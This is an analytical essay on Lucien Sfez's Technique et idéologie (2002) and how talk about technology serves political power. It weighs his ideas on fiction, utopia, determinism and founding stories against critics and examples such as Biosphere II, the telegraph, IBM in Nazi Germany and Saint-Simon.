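# Lucien Sfez's Technique et idéologie: how talk about technology serves power

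## The book, its author and its key distinctions

*Technique et idéologie: un enjeu de pouvoir* (roughly, "Technique and Ideology: A Stake in the Contest for Power") is a book by the French political scientist Lucien Sfez (1937–2018), published in Paris by Éditions du Seuil in 2002. Sfez argues that technology gets much of its political force from the stories people tell about it. His article *La technique comme fiction* (2002), which refers readers to the book for the full treatment, makes the stronger claim that fiction drives technique and, through technique, politics. Stories about technology persuade people and spread, but in his view they have so far founded no political order. Pierre Musso, his former doctoral student, still cites him on this point in *Le désir technologique de Dieu* (2019).

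### From decisions to machines

Sfez came to politics from law. His first book, in 1966, was about Maurice Hauriou, a law dean at Toulouse, from whom he took the view that institutions rest on ideas. He taught at Paris-Dauphine and then at Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne, and in 1987 he founded a journal of communication, technology and power, which the Paris research foundation FMSH describes in *Quaderni* (2017). He wrote *Critique de la décision* (1973) about decision-making, which he later described in *Une nouvelle idée du sacré* (2005) as an ideology of executives and managers. *Critique de la communication* (1988) treated communication as another ideology. In it he coined the word *tautisme*, from "tautology" and "autism", for the condition of people who sit stunned before a screen and take its repetitions for proof. He then visited laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe to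 look for the next dominant ideology, but thought he had found mainly a utopia, the dream of perfect health, which is the subject of *La santé parfaite* (1995). He published *Technique et idéologie* in 2002.

Bernard Miège (2007), a communication scholar at Grenoble, asked why Sfez, a jurist, had turned to communication. He was reviewing *Politique, communication et technologies*, a volume of essays in Sfez's honour. Miège dated the turn to 1984, after a stay in California, but still found continuity in the work, which moves from the theory of institutions to symbolic politics, then to what Sfez called the *sur-code* ("over-code"), to communication, and finally to fictional stories about technique. The over-code came out of studies of urban planning. People who take part in a planning decision each speak the code of their own position, so somebody has to translate, and the translation can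 change the decision in ways nobody intended. On this reading, the 2002 book applies Hauriou's concern to new material, raising the question of whether a story about machines could found an institution, if institutions rest on ideas.

Sfez was writing around the end of the dot-com boom, when enthusiasts for the "new economy" expected computing and internet firms to pull the old economy along, or even replace it. *La France dans la société de l'information* (1999) claimed that France was entering a new world of dematerialised growth and had fallen incomprehensibly behind during the 1990s. In July 2000 *Le Monde* carried a remark by the politician Alain Madelin that in this new world the fast beat the slow, where once the big had beaten the small. Jewsiewicki and Pastinelli (2000), in *The Ethnography of the Digital World*, quote it as the consensus of the moment. In the 2002 article, Sfez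 dismissed the internet as a clever piece of tinkering from the 1960s and 1970s that joined the computer to the telephone. He was more troubled that leading politicians of every party were giving up tested principles of political organisation for slogans favoured by Bill Gates of Microsoft and Nicholas Negroponte of MIT.

### Technique and technology

Sfez distinguishes *technique* from *technology*, where English uses one word for both. He explained the distinction most plainly in December 2007, at the end of a semester in Brazil, in an interview that Álvaro Nunes Larangeira (2008) published as *Lucien Sfez e a tecnologia vista como narrativa*. *Technique* means the technical objects themselves, which are concrete, have a history and develop out of one another. *Technology*, going by its etymology, means discourse about those objects. People produce this discourse to carry the objects along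 and give them a glorious or detestable future, as if, Sfez said, the objects could not stand on their usefulness and needed a kind of novel to enchant them.

With a home computer, the machine is technique and the talk of "interactivity" used to sell it is technology. According to Sfez, marketing people came up with interactivity about fifteen years before the interview as an argument for selling computers, with a story about easier conversation between friends. He said it had turned out to have no social effect, and offered as proof that Nicolas Sarkozy won the presidency even though French bloggers had written horrors about him. One election is weak evidence for such a categorical claim, but the distinction between the machine and the sales talk doesn't depend on it.

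Sfez also counts condemnation of technique as technology. He puts Negroponte and the philosopher Pierre Lévy, who see technique leading humanity to a glorious future, in the same class as Paul Virilio, the French theorist who likened the damage from computing to that of the atomic bomb. Sfez had no objection to the technical objects themselves. He told Nunes Larangeira that medicines and transplants help people live better, and that talk of humans turning into cyborgs was empty.

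Sfez does not always keep to his own vocabulary. In the same interview he says that technology is not our enemy, by which he means drugs and surgery. The 2002 article uses "technique" and "technology" as near synonyms. But his argument depends on the strict sense, because his claim that technology is a story would be plainly false if "technology" included kidney transplants.

### Why fiction does not mean illusion

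Sfez uses "fiction" to mean a plausible story, and he warns on the first page of the 2002 article that it does not mean illusion. A fiction has to be close enough to everyday life for people to believe it, and far enough away to leave room for their imagination. People may then build what the story describes, and it becomes part of reality.

His standard example is Biosphere II, a sealed glass building in Oracle, in the Arizona desert. Its designers recreated five of the Earth's main habitats under the glass, with some 3,400 plant species by Sfez's count. From 1991 to 1993, four men and four women lived inside, breathing the air that the plants produced and eating what they could grow or raise. As Sfez describes it, the project aimed to work out how to purify the planet and to prepare for leaving it for Mars. The building was as solid as any other, but nobody would have built it without a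 story about a second Earth and a cleaner humanity, and that story continued to govern how people saw the results. The crew's cholesterol fell very low and their health was superb by medical criteria, though Sfez notes drily that they had gone hungry for two years to achieve this.

American writers had worked this way for a century. Sfez, drawing on the historian Howard Segal, counts 160 technological utopias between 1883 and 1933, among them Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), which had millions of readers. Their writers were often engineers, industrialists, architects or telegraph operators. Plans, associations and schemes to reorganise schools, courts and firms grew up alongside the novels, and Segal saw little difference between the vision in the novels and the vision in the schemes. The American utopias described their country in the near future, whereas European ones had described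 places that readers knew to be out of reach. This history is better evidence for Sfez's argument than Biosphere II, which was one eccentric building. It still doesn't show how far the novels influenced events and how far they merely accompanied them.

The drawback of this definition is that no outcome could show that a forecast was never fiction. If people build the thing, Sfez can call it a fiction that came true, and if they don't, it remains a fiction. So the word by itself does not help readers judge whether a particular promise about a machine is sound.

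### Ideology and utopia

In the interview, Sfez distinguishes two functions a story can have. Ideology justifies what exists and hides its contradictions, inequalities and exploitation, while utopia mobilises people and pushes them towards better days. Sfez took the pair from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, author of *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), and saw them as two ends of one line, so a single story can have something of both.

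Sfez used the project to map the human genome as his example of a mixture of ideology and utopia. He reports in the 2005 article that researchers in serious American laboratories were looking for genes that make people violent or homeless. This search was ideological, because a society pleased with itself would rather find the cause of homelessness in the body than anywhere else. The same researchers were utopian when they spoke of a Holy Grail and of replacing "bad" genes with "good" ones until the body was perfect. Sfez judged the utopian side to be much stronger.

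Miège reports a different definition of ideology, which Musso had drawn from Sfez's work. It defines ideology as the claim to state the Truth from a place that produces founding words and the norms for what a society accepts as true. Musso's version emphasizes the speaker's position rather than what an ideology conceals, which is the focus of the interview. It explains why people give more weight to a forecast from a minister or a famous laboratory than to the same forecast from a man in a bar.

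Sfez told Nunes Larangeira that the 2002 book sets out five marks for recognising a utopia. The 2005 article applies the same five to old books and to Biosphere II.

| Mark of utopia | In older utopias and missions | In Biosphere II |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated place | An island behind ramparts or rough seas | A sealed glass building in the desert |
| A narrator in complete command | Thomas More's readers do not notice that his island will not fit on a map | Researchers whose word lay people cannot dispute |
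| Hygiene and transparency | No tobacco in Étienne Cabet's Icaria, and a vote on what people eat | Strict rules of life, which the crew wanted for everyone |
| Technique as the solution | King Utopus cuts through an isthmus and has his island at a stroke | Machines without which there would be no project |
| A return to the origin | Missionaries rename and rehouse American Indians to restore a "true" Christian origin | A purity from before the ills of society |

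The philosopher Louis Marin tried to draw a map of Utopia from More's text and failed, because each chapter describes a territory that the other chapters rule out. Sfez's claim about King Utopus is less convincing. He says that More never explains how the king cut the isthmus and leaves it to "technique", but in More's text the inhabitants and the king's soldiers dig the channel.

A list like this can be made to fit nearly anything, and Sfez sometimes applies it too loosely. He counts genetics laboratories as islands because their staff guard secrets from competitors, but by that standard any firm with patents would be an island. The list can at least produce a negative result, though. In the interview, Sfez tests communication against it and finds a poor fit. Communication promises to end isolation, the narrator's control is doubtful, and there is no return to an origin unless somebody adds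 ecology. He concludes that perfect health is a far more powerful story than communication ever was.

### What changes when the object of study is discourse

Before Sfez, theorists of technology and politics had mostly asked about machines or the people who run them. In the oldest view, technology is a neutral tool that supplies the means to ends set by politics, religion or the family. In the nineteenth century, Henri de Saint-Simon and his followers raised the question of technocracy, or rule by experts. Defenders of technocracy hold that technical solutions are above party interest.

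Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist and theologian, gave technique a much larger role. He used the word for all the methods, in every field, that people arrive at by reason for the sake of efficiency. From 1935 until his death in 1994, he argued that technique was the defining force of the twentieth century (International Jacques Ellul Society, 2004). The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up the worry that technology slips out of political control, and added that some artefacts have political arrangements built into them.

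Jürgen Habermas's 1968 essay, *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*, has the title closest to that of Sfez's book. Habermas argued that modern states justify themselves by growth and competent management, so questions about how people want to live are treated as technical problems and drop out of public debate. In *Préface à l'édition française*, Andrew Feenberg recalls that his own first book on the philosophy of technology defended the idea that technique is an ideology, following Herbert Marcuse and Martin Heidegger.

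Sfez's title has "and" where Habermas's has "as". The difference matters because Habermas and the early Feenberg locate ideology in technical reason and the way it works in society, while Sfez locates it in what people say about technical objects. In the 2002 article he writes that only the discourse about a thing seduces, never the thing itself. He did not invent the distinction between *technique* and *technologie*, since Ellul had already used *technologie* in its literal sense of discourse on technique in *Le bluff technologique* (1988). But Ellul still held that technique itself remakes society. Sfez dropped this determinism, which he thought was impossible to refute and all the more comfortable for that reason. By Sfez's definitions, Ellul's dark account of technique is itself *technologie*, as is Negroponte's cheerful one.

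Sfez's focus on talk about technology gives political scientists something definite to study. It is hard to establish whether the internet transforms society, but they can look up in speeches, advertisements and reports who announced that it would, to whom, and what they stood to gain.

Miège objects that Sfez's thought unfolds only in the realm of ideas. For Miège, information and communication are also a way of managing society, rooted in the material structures of the dominant mode of production. He says he was no more convinced in 2007 than at a conference with Sfez in 1988. Sfez's 2002 article contains the start of a reply. Sfez observes that historians of technique know of mills and ingenious machines that could appear in one country at a given time but not in another, and of inventions that led nowhere. He explains that an invention, like a fiction, must fit people's shared beliefs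 and habits, which include religion, family lore and rules about food. He does not list wages, ownership or the price of materials, so his reply tends to support Miège's objection.

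## How a story about technology comes to pass for fact

In the 2002 article, Sfez worries less about computer advertisements, which most people can recognise as sales pitches, than about works of history, philosophy, ethics or social anthropology in which machines appear as plain facts, as if nobody were telling the story. He thinks such writing gives a story the standing of an objective description, and that this matters more than whether it praises or condemns technique. He attributes this effect to three habits of thought, which he calls *chosisme* (reification), determinism and fetishism.

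### Reification, determinism and fetishism

Reification means treating a story about technology as if it were the thing itself. A historian can line up the water mill, the steam engine and the electric motor and describe an advance from each to the next, but that advance is the historian's way of ordering the machines. Sfez objects to people who speak of progress as if it existed apart from the sequences they describe. His example is Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science, who proposed a "parliament of things". It is a poor example, because Latour's parliament consists of people who speak on behalf of things and have to answer for doing so.

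A writer who treats technique as something independent can easily go on to treat it as the cause of everything else. This is technological determinism, the view that technical objects determine what form a society takes. Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, divided history into a tribal age, an age of writing and an electronic age that would be tribal again. Sfez traces this scheme back through Lewis Mumford and Patrick Geddes to the anarchist Peter Kropotkin, and complains that everything in this literature is too general.

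Sfez borrows his best line against the story from James Carey, an American scholar of communication. Carey wrote in *Quaderni*, Sfez's own journal, that people had attached all the values of electronic communication to the telegraph first, with the same mixture of fantasy, propaganda and truth. Carey's *Communication as Culture* (1989) gives many examples. In 1838 Samuel Morse predicted that the wires would make "one neighborhood of the whole country". In 1858, three years before the American Civil War, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick thought it impossible for old prejudices and hostilities to survive an instrument that let nations exchange thoughts.

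Sfez enjoys the remark as a joke at the expense of McLuhan and his imitators. But Carey included "truth" in the mixture and took McLuhan more seriously than Sfez did. In *Media after McLuhan*, an English extract from what is evidently the same article, Carey credits McLuhan with opening a new line of historical research by treating media as things people think with.

Sfez uses "fetishism" to mean taking a part for the whole, and the "new economy" is his main example. He accepts that an economist who wants to study machines has to separate them from the labour, materials and management around them. He objects when nobody puts them back after the analysis, because technique then stands for production, and production for the entire economy. Enthusiasts for the new economy added another substitution at the start of this chain by letting a few techniques stand for technique in general. As a result,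 the fortunes of some internet firms are taken to show how a whole country will earn its living.

Sfez undoes the chain by renaming its parts. He calls the "new technologies" old techniques and the "new economy" the market for computers, telephones and televisions. By the time his article appeared in June 2002, the Nasdaq index, which included many of the internet firms, had lost more than two-thirds of its value since March 2000. The fall embarrassed the enthusiasts, but it does not settle whether they were wrong. Fetishism is a mistake in reasoning, and people who reason badly can still reach a true conclusion.

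### The Marbot case

Sfez uses a literary case, taken from the French philosopher Jean-Marie Schaeffer, to explain how readers stop noticing that a story is a story. In 1977 the German writer Wolfgang Hildesheimer published a biography of Mozart that became well known. In 1981 he published *Marbot. Eine Biographie*, the life of an invented English theorist of art, Sir Andrew Marbot. In the book, Marbot is born in 1801, meets Goethe, Byron and Schopenhauer, has an affair with his own mother, and disappears in 1830, perhaps by suicide. According to Schaeffer, some German critics congratulated Hildesheimer on rescuing a fascinating figure from oblivion.

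Schaeffer gives four reasons why the invention worked. Readers knew Hildesheimer as a biographer, the book was labelled a biography on the cover, and he imitated the way biographers write. He also placed his hero, Marbot, among real people such as Goethe, which made Marbot seem real too. He even included family portraits, which were really pictures of other people.

It is less clear how many critics Hildesheimer fooled. In *No joke*, a letter printed in the *London Review of Books* in September 1982, he complained that the magazine's reviewer had missed the point. He also listed diaries and letters in which Marbot does not appear. But the reviewer, J. P. Stern, had probably understood. His review, *Sweet Sin*, suggests that the *Dictionary of National Biography* left Marbot out from prudishness, and it ends by calling him "ghostly". The editor replied to Hildesheimer that it was to Stern's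 credit that Hildesheimer assumed he believed in Marbot.

Sfez's lesson still holds. He argues that the opposite of plausible fiction is fiction that resembles reality too closely. Hildesheimer removed the distance from reality that fiction needs, and some readers mistook what he wrote for a factual report.

### How histories of machines announce the future

Sfez thinks that many histories of technique remove the distance too, usually without their authors intending it. A history of France is about abstractions such as the nation, and its reader can put it down and go back to work, but a history of technique ends with objects that the reader uses every day. Because he can see these objects in front of him, they seem to confirm everything that came before. The author can then use this apparent confirmation to support predictions about what comes next. Sfez sums up the message as "this is where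 we are, this is what awaits us", with the implication that it will arrive whatever we wish. He exempts the historian Bertrand Gille, whose accounts allowed for feedback between the parts of a technical system, and blames writers who turned the same material into a linear story.

The comparison with Marbot isn't exact. Marbot's readers could look him up in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and find no entry, whereas someone who checks a history of computing will find that most of it is right. But a forecast for the next thirty years can't be checked yet, so its credibility comes entirely from the accurate history that precedes it. This is probably the most useful idea in the article, because it helps readers see where to be suspicious.

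Sfez finds a similar gap in what he calls utopian science fiction. This fiction joins a remote past of dinosaurs to a remote future and skips the present, the only period readers could check for themselves. Pictures make the story more believable because viewers assume that what they see must be true.

### Can anyone refute determinism?

Sfez calls determinism a *question indécidable*, an undecidable question. He argues that no proof or test can settle it, so people can only give ideological answers, based on their desires and their view of the world.

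Sfez has a good case about broad claims, such as the claim that electronic media return humanity to tribal life. Two countries with the same television sets and very different politics ought to count against this. But a believer can always reply that one country is changing more slowly, or that its old institutions are delaying the change, and there is no world without television to compare with.

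The argument also applies to Sfez. If evidence can't settle whether technique determines society, his rejection of determinism is itself a worldview. He could accept that, but he would then have to stop writing as if he were correcting an error.

It also covers less ground than he needs. Researchers can study what one device did in one place. For the telegraph, Carey recommends detailed work at a couple of sites where its effects show most clearly, rather than a direct attempt to study its effects as a whole. Before the telegraph, wheat could sell at very different prices in Pittsburgh, Cincinnati and St. Louis, because news from one market reached the others too late to matter. A historian can look up whether the gaps narrowed after the telegraph arrived.

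The millennium bug, another of Sfez's examples, is harder to judge. Sfez treats the expected worldwide computer failure of 1 January 2000 as a fictional breakdown that showed how much people loved technique. The programming fault was real, and engineers spent years repairing it. The lack of widespread failures that night could mean that the repairs worked or that people had exaggerated the danger. To find out, one can compare organisations that repaired their systems with others that did little.

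Sfez partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says that serious authors never practise this simple determinism. He names Elizabeth Eisenstein, who studied the effects of printing, and Jack Goody, who studied those of writing.

### IBM and the punch cards

Sfez is angriest at the idea, which he calls the latest absurdity, that IBM and its punch cards were to blame for the Nazi concentration camps. He asks whether the railways also caused the death trains. His target is the American journalist Edwin Black, whose 2001 book traced the dealings between IBM, its German subsidiary Dehomag and the Nazi state. Dehomag leased out machines that sorted punched cards at high speed, and it designed the cards for each job. Technicians serviced the machines about once a month, even in or near concentration camps. German officials used the machines for censuses, railways and slave labour.

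Black, in *IBM and the Holocaust*, does not make the claim that Sfez mocks. His introduction insists that "the Holocaust would still have occurred without IBM", through bullets, death marches and lists on paper. He names Hitler's hatred of the Jews as the driving force, and attributes the speed and scale of the killing to the machines. He also wants to hold IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson, to account, which would make little sense if the punch cards had determined everything by themselves.

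Black does invite the misreading. He calls IBM's help "indispensable", and a course paper on MIT OpenCourseWare, following the reviewer Gabriel Schoenfeld, argues that allegations throughout the book contradict the disclaimer. In his *New York Times* review, *'I.B.M. and the Holocaust'*, Bernstein (2001) also took Black to assume that the Germans could not have managed without the machines. In *IBM and the Holocaust*, an article with the same title as the book, Black (2021) claimed that without IBM there would have been a Holocaust with hundreds of thousands of victims, and that IBM helped to create the one with six million. This is an enormous claim about one device, but it is not determinism in Sfez's sense, and historians can test it.

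Black's main evidence was a comparison between the Netherlands and France. In the Netherlands, where punch-card systems were well established, the Germans deported and murdered 73 per cent of the Jewish population. In France, where a member of the Resistance, René Carmille, had sabotaged the card system, the figure was about 25 per cent. Bernstein objected that historians had long explained the difference by other factors, including the division of France into two zones and the terrain of the two countries.

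The historian Saul Friedländer pointed out in *Was IBM Good For the Jews?* (2001) that foreign Jews in France fared far worse than French Jews, most of whom escaped. If the lack of punch cards had been decisive, the SS and the French police could not have found the foreign Jews either. In Warsaw, the Germans processed a census of the Jewish population within two days in October 1939, probably by machine. But when the deportations began in July 1942, the Jewish police did not need alphabetical lists to bring 6,000 people a day to the assembly square. Across most of Eastern Europe, the Germans ordered Jews to report at a given place and time.

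This badly weakens Black's large claim, but not a smaller one. Friedländer thinks that machine-sorted lists probably did underlie the deportations from Germany and the territories it annexed, as two German historians had shown in 1984. Sfez cannot easily use the case either way. He says that the demographer Hervé Le Bras and the historian Annette Wieviorka had already refuted Black's thesis in *Le Monde*. If they had, it cannot be an example of a determinism that nobody can refute. A sensible answer to his question about the railways is that trains did not cause the genocide, but that without them the Germans could hardly have brought so many people from across Europe to a few killing centres.

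### The internet and the blogs

Sfez was right that the internet was already old in 2002, but a technique's age is a poor guide to how much it will change. Carey notes that in the telegraph's early months, people used it to play chess over long distances, and businesses were slow to see how else they could use it.

Over the next two decades, newspapers lost much of their advertising income to websites, and many shops lost their customers. Amazon and Google, both products of the dot-com years, became two of the most valuable companies in the world. Sfez was still right that the slogans of the boom were too grand, because people went on needing food, housing, steel and hospitals, and no "new economy" replaced the businesses that supplied them. But he was wrong to suggest that a clever bit of tinkering with the telephone could not have large effects.

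Sfez's verdict on blogs and the Sarkozy election has held up less well. By 2007 he already had reason to doubt it. In 2005 Étienne Chouard, a schoolteacher from the Marseille area, put an argument against the proposed European constitution on his website, and a very large number of people read it before French voters rejected the treaty. In late 2018 the "yellow vest" protesters organised largely through Facebook, and the government abandoned a planned rise in fuel tax.

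Neither case shows that the technique caused the result. Voters had their own reasons for disliking the treaty, and drivers were angry about the price of fuel. But "no social effect" is also a claim about what a technique does, so it needs the same sort of evidence as the claim that blogs changed everything.

### What objects do without determining anything

An object can structure social life by making some arrangements easy and others awkward, without dictating which ones people choose. One can therefore reject the view that machines decide what a society becomes without concluding that only the talk about them matters. Sociologists and historians who share Sfez's interest in stories about technology have mostly continued to study the objects as well, whereas Sfez sets them aside.

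Carey's account of the telegraph describes effects that Sfez misses, and none of them depended on anyone believing that the telegraph would end hatred between nations. Words were expensive to send, so correspondents wired the bare facts and somebody else wrote up the story at the other end. Wire services sold the same news to papers of every party and had to drop partisan language. Before the telegraph, the Boston and Worcester Railroad kept horses every five miles so that riders could warn engineers of an approaching collision. With it, one office could control the trains along many miles of track. Governments in London could give orders to colonial governors who had previously been out of reach. The telegraph changed who could run the British Empire and from where, though it was not the reason Britain had one.

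Sfez has a reasonable reply. He told Nunes Larangeira that technical objects are "concrete realities", so he does not deny that they do things. In the book he explains that he chose to examine kinds of discourse, and the ambitions of the people who use them, rather than the objects. He and Carey could then divide the work, with Carey asking what the telegraph did to wheat prices and Sfez asking why investors, ministers and clergymen were so keen to have telegraphs. But if Sfez studies only the talk about computers, he has no basis for saying that interactivity had no social effect.

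## Who speaks for technology, and how far their stories reach

In the central chapters of *Technique et idéologie*, Sfez asked who talks about technology, which matters if people are won over more by the talk about machines than by the machines themselves. In his review for the Spanish sociology journal *REIS*, Jesús Romero Moñivas (2006) reports that Sfez traced the images of technology to engineers, investors and advertisers. Sfez then asked whether any of them had a story strong enough to reorganise the state.

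### Engineers, investors and advertisers

Engineers know the most about technical objects but, in Sfez's account, tell the weakest stories about them. They talk about particular devices and how they work, so their images stay scattered and nobody could build a view of society from them.

When investors (people in industry and finance, as Sfez uses the word) talk about society, they swing between promising a better world and worrying about the competition. Sfez concludes that such divided talk cannot give a society its structure. Alain Madelin was a politician, but his remark that the fast now beat the slow shows the same problem, because the new world he announced was itself a competition.

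The remaining group is the advertisers. According to Romero Moñivas, Sfez found their images the most coherent of all because they leave out the technical side. Advertisers make a point of talking about freedom, kindness, love and nature, and they take their inspiration from sociologists and anthropologists. Sfez had noticed this borrowing long before. Around 1980 he wrote *Réflexions pour les lecteurs de « Critique communiste »*, a letter to a Marxist journal that had attacked one of his books. He listed images that novelists and scholars had put into circulation, such as the festival, the society of equals and the potlatch (a ceremonial giving of gifts), and observed that the press and advertising relied on material derived from them.

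Leaving out the machine helps a story about technology. A picture of a grandmother laughing on a video call suits any brand of telephone and will still suit next year's model. It also shows no particular product that a customer could return as faulty. The story of "interactivity" left out the machine in the same way.

For Sfez, understanding a machine does not supply a persuasive story about what it is for, and experts often get theirs from somebody else. In the letter he described administrators and politicians as users of other people's images. They built new towns in the manner of Jules Verne, with an agora for festivities, and the paved deck stayed empty. The planners evidently knew how to build a deck, but their idea that festivities would take place there did not come from engineering.

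Experts still matter because they make the story believable, as the researchers did at Biosphere II. Technocrats also rely on the assumption that technical solutions are neutral, which engineering cannot prove. Romero Moñivas, following the German sociologist Werner Rammert, calls this assumption false.

Sfez's division of labour is too neat, though. Engineers wrote many of the American utopias he cites. He could reply that an engineer who writes a utopian novel is no longer speaking as an engineer, but that would make his claim that engineers tell no coherent stories true almost by definition.

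The three groups also leave out civil servants. In 1978 Simon Nora and Alain Minc, two senior French officials, wrote a report for the government on computerisation. Musso (2000), in *Le cyberespace, figure de l'utopie technologique réticulaire*, credits them with setting the terms of discussion about communication for decades by making the move to an "information society" an imperative. The omission is strange for Sfez. Taïeb and Candel (2020), in *Fictions du pouvoir*, a tribute in the journal he founded, describe him as on the lookout for the state's new "clerics" and the ways they used their imagination to legitimise its policies.

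### A morganatic marriage

Sfez calls the union of technology and politics a "morganatic marriage", in which a prince marries a woman of lower rank who shares his household but not his title. Romero Moñivas explains that technology has always been the servant and is now also the mistress of the household.

Sfez thinks the marriage has reversed the old order, in which technology only supplied the means. People now look to technology for the ends, and politics becomes the means of reaching them. *La France dans la société de l'information* (1999), for example, says that France had fallen behind, which assumes that it was already travelling towards a known destination. Once readers accept that assumption, ministers only have to decide how to speed up, and nobody has to argue for the destination.

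Romero Moñivas is reminded here of Ellul and Winner, and this does sound like their fear of technology out of control. But if technology in Sfez's sense is talk, the people talking set the ends and attribute them to the machines. That is less hopeless than the situation Ellul describes, because one can ask a minister or an advertiser for reasons.

The 1980 letter suggests why politicians would agree to the marriage. Sfez was puzzled that representative government survives even though nearly everyone since Rousseau, including Marx, has pointed out its faults. A representative speaks for distant people, most of whom he doesn't know. Sfez thought this arrangement was too abstract to hold anyone's loyalty, and that politicians of the left and the right made up for it with images and rituals they officially disdained. Such politicians have an obvious use for images of technology that others have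 already made attractive.

In the 2002 article, Sfez argues that once a history of technique replaces political history as the nation's memory, rulers can count on technique to unite citizens and to stand for the whole life of the country. They also expect technique's exponential growth to increase their own power. He recalls that the kings of France needed chroniclers to attest that they were kings. A president who opens a new railway line in front of the cameras is doing something similar.

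Sfez adds that rulers believe they can count on this growth, but he gives no case in which it made a ruler more powerful. Taïeb and Candel even see the habit as a sign of weakness, writing that politicians took up communication and technology as if these were the last resources of a cornered state.

### From images to a founding story

Sfez says that images of technique have a strong impact on society. He calls this impact "insemination", a term he defines on page 224 of the book, in a passage Romero Moñivas quotes. This is hard to reconcile with Sfez's remark to Nunes Larangeira that interactivity, a clear example of an advertiser's image, had had no social effect. Perhaps he meant only that it had changed no election, but that would be a much smaller claim.

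According to Sfez, the images lack a "symbolic operation", the step that turns many streams of images into one image that can mobilise people. An advertisement can reach more people than a rally but leave them sitting at home. Sfez had used the same pair of terms in the letter with a slightly different meaning. There, symbolic operations were great unifying rituals that become necessary when images are not enough. His examples were General de Gaulle on his hilltop and the "communions" of political militants who expect a radiant future.

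Sfez compares technology with two stories that, in his view, did have founding power. In the story of the social contract, people without a government agree to set one up. No such meeting took place, but the story allows citizens to say that a government rules by their consent, and to write constitutions on that basis. In the story of primitive communism, early human beings held their goods in common. This makes private property look like something that began and could therefore end, and revolutionaries can present the future they want as the recovery of something lost.

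Sfez reviews the conditions that a founding fiction must meet and concludes that stories about technology cannot found an institution, at least for the moment. He recognises that the question is paradoxical, because people present technology as having nothing to do with institutions, and much of its appeal to politicians comes from that.

Sfez's verdict is plausible, but the test is less clear than it looks. Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, and well over a century passed before the American and French revolutionaries wrote constitutions in the name of the people. An observer in 1680 could have said of the social contract exactly what Sfez says of technology, so Sfez was right to include "for the moment".

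The social contract wasn't a single image either. Hobbes used it to defend an absolute sovereign, Locke to defend a right of resistance, and Rousseau to place sovereignty in the people. If one image can cover all of these, it isn't obvious that "progress" is too scattered to qualify. A better explanation of the difference may be that every version of the contract sets out who may command people and why, while talk of progress is about something to come and leaves open who should be in charge when it arrives.

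By the standard Sfez set in the letter, it is good that technology cannot unite a nation behind one image. He hoped that politics would break up into many small, loosely joined groups, and wrote that little gods do less harm than big ones.

### Saint-Simon's pump, steam engine and organism

Sfez's own example of images joined into a whole comes from Henri de Saint-Simon and his last book, *Nouveau christianisme* (1825). Saint-Simon imagined a complete society, with its distribution of goods and tasks, techniques, civic morality and lay religion. By his own admission, he started from a few mechanical and bodily images, which Sfez sets out in the 2002 article.

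One was the pump, which sends a fluid back and forth. Another was the steam engine with its ball governor, a pair of spinning weights that rise as the engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam, which keeps the engine at a steady pace. The living organism then combined the two, since the heart is a pump and the blood vessels distribute the blood in a self-regulating way.

The last step was to treat society as such an organism. As Musso explains, Saint-Simon compared money to blood. The same state could hold people down by force, as in what he called the feudal system, or let money circulate, as in the industrial system, and a small displacement inside the state would turn one system into the other. Readers could learn from this image what was wrong with their society (a blockage), what to do about it, and who would benefit, because Saint-Simon promised that general communication would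 help the poorest most. They could learn none of this from an engineer's drawing of a pump. An advertiser's picture of happy friends might suggest that life could be better, but not what a government should do about it.

Saint-Simon's followers applied the image to actual machines. In February 1832 one of them, Michel Chevalier, wrote in the newspaper *Le Globe* that the railway was "the most perfect symbol of universal association". In 1836 he added that better transport reduced the distance between classes as well as between places, so that improving communication was a way to create equality and democracy, though the French railways later carried the classes in separate carriages. Musso argues that the disciples reversed Saint-Simon's reasoning, which had moved from society to the network. They began with the network and expected it to change society by itself.

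This history is a difficulty for Sfez, because if pumps, engines and railways could combine into one mobilising image in the 1830s, then talk about technology can perform a symbolic operation after all. Musso seems to think it can. According to IEA Nantes, an institute for advanced study, he wrote his state thesis on the "symbolic operation" of telecommunications and Saint-Simonian philosophy. In the 2000 article he says flatly that technique plays the symbolic role in disenchanted societies. Sfez grants that Saint-Simon's fiction held its images together for a long time, and he cites Musso for the view that it is more influential now than ever.

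Sfez could still say that the fiction founded no state. The Saint-Simonian church soon broke up, and its former members went on to build railways and banks under whatever regime France had. Chevalier negotiated the 1860 free-trade treaty with Britain for Napoleon III. They had a great deal of influence without needing a new constitution. But if Sfez answers this way, he has to separate joining images from founding a political order with the result, which his test treats as one thing, because the Saint-Simonians did only the first.

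### Who pays, and which questions nobody asks

Miège's complaint that Sfez stays in the realm of ideas is strongest against Sfez's account of the three groups of speakers. In practice, investors put up the money and firms hire advertisers, but Sfez treats investors and advertisers as if they were rival authors. These business relationships could explain the pattern he found. A firm pays its engineers to make a device work, so they talk about the device. It pays an advertising agency to sell to as many people as possible, so the agency has good reason to drop whatever is difficult or divisive. The coherence of the advertisers' images would then come more from the agency's contract with its client than from the advertisers' reading in anthropology.

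Sfez had answered a similar objection from Jean-Pierre Garnier in the 1980 letter. He argued that it was not idealist to say that an inherited cultural form guides political action, because he was studying the conditions in which people produce certain theories and practices. He also rejected a "single law of capital" as the final explanation of everything, citing Marx and the French Marxist philosopher Althusser for the view that politics or culture can dominate in some modes of production. This is a fair reply to someone who says that only money counts, but it does not address Miège's milder claim that communication is *also* rooted in material structures.

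Miège's objection does not make Sfez's description of the stories wrong. Miège finds some of the analyses illuminating, and agrees with the communication scholar Serge Proulx that Sfez offers a bracing critique of the techno-political narrative, which Proulx says decision-makers construct. A critic can describe accurately what an advertisement promises without knowing who paid for it, but has to know about the money to explain why that promise, rather than another, is on every wall in the city.

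Pascal Robert (2015), an ally of Sfez, attacks sociologists who explain information and communication technologies by a collective "imaginary". In *L'imaginaire des TIC en questions*, he quotes Sfez's complaint that the word raises technique to the rank of Art. Sfez preferred to speak of mere imagery, which has no symbolic key to hold it together. Robert goes further and suggests that technique may be incapable of producing symbols at all. He argues that it produces only functions, so people who long for networks that are at last "social" get chatter.

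Robert moves too quickly from the machine to the talk about it. If he were right, Sfez should have written "never" instead of "for the moment". A steam engine produces no meaning, but neither does a signed sheet of parchment. People gave meaning to both by telling stories about them, and Saint-Simon's followers found enough meaning in the railway to make it part of a religion.

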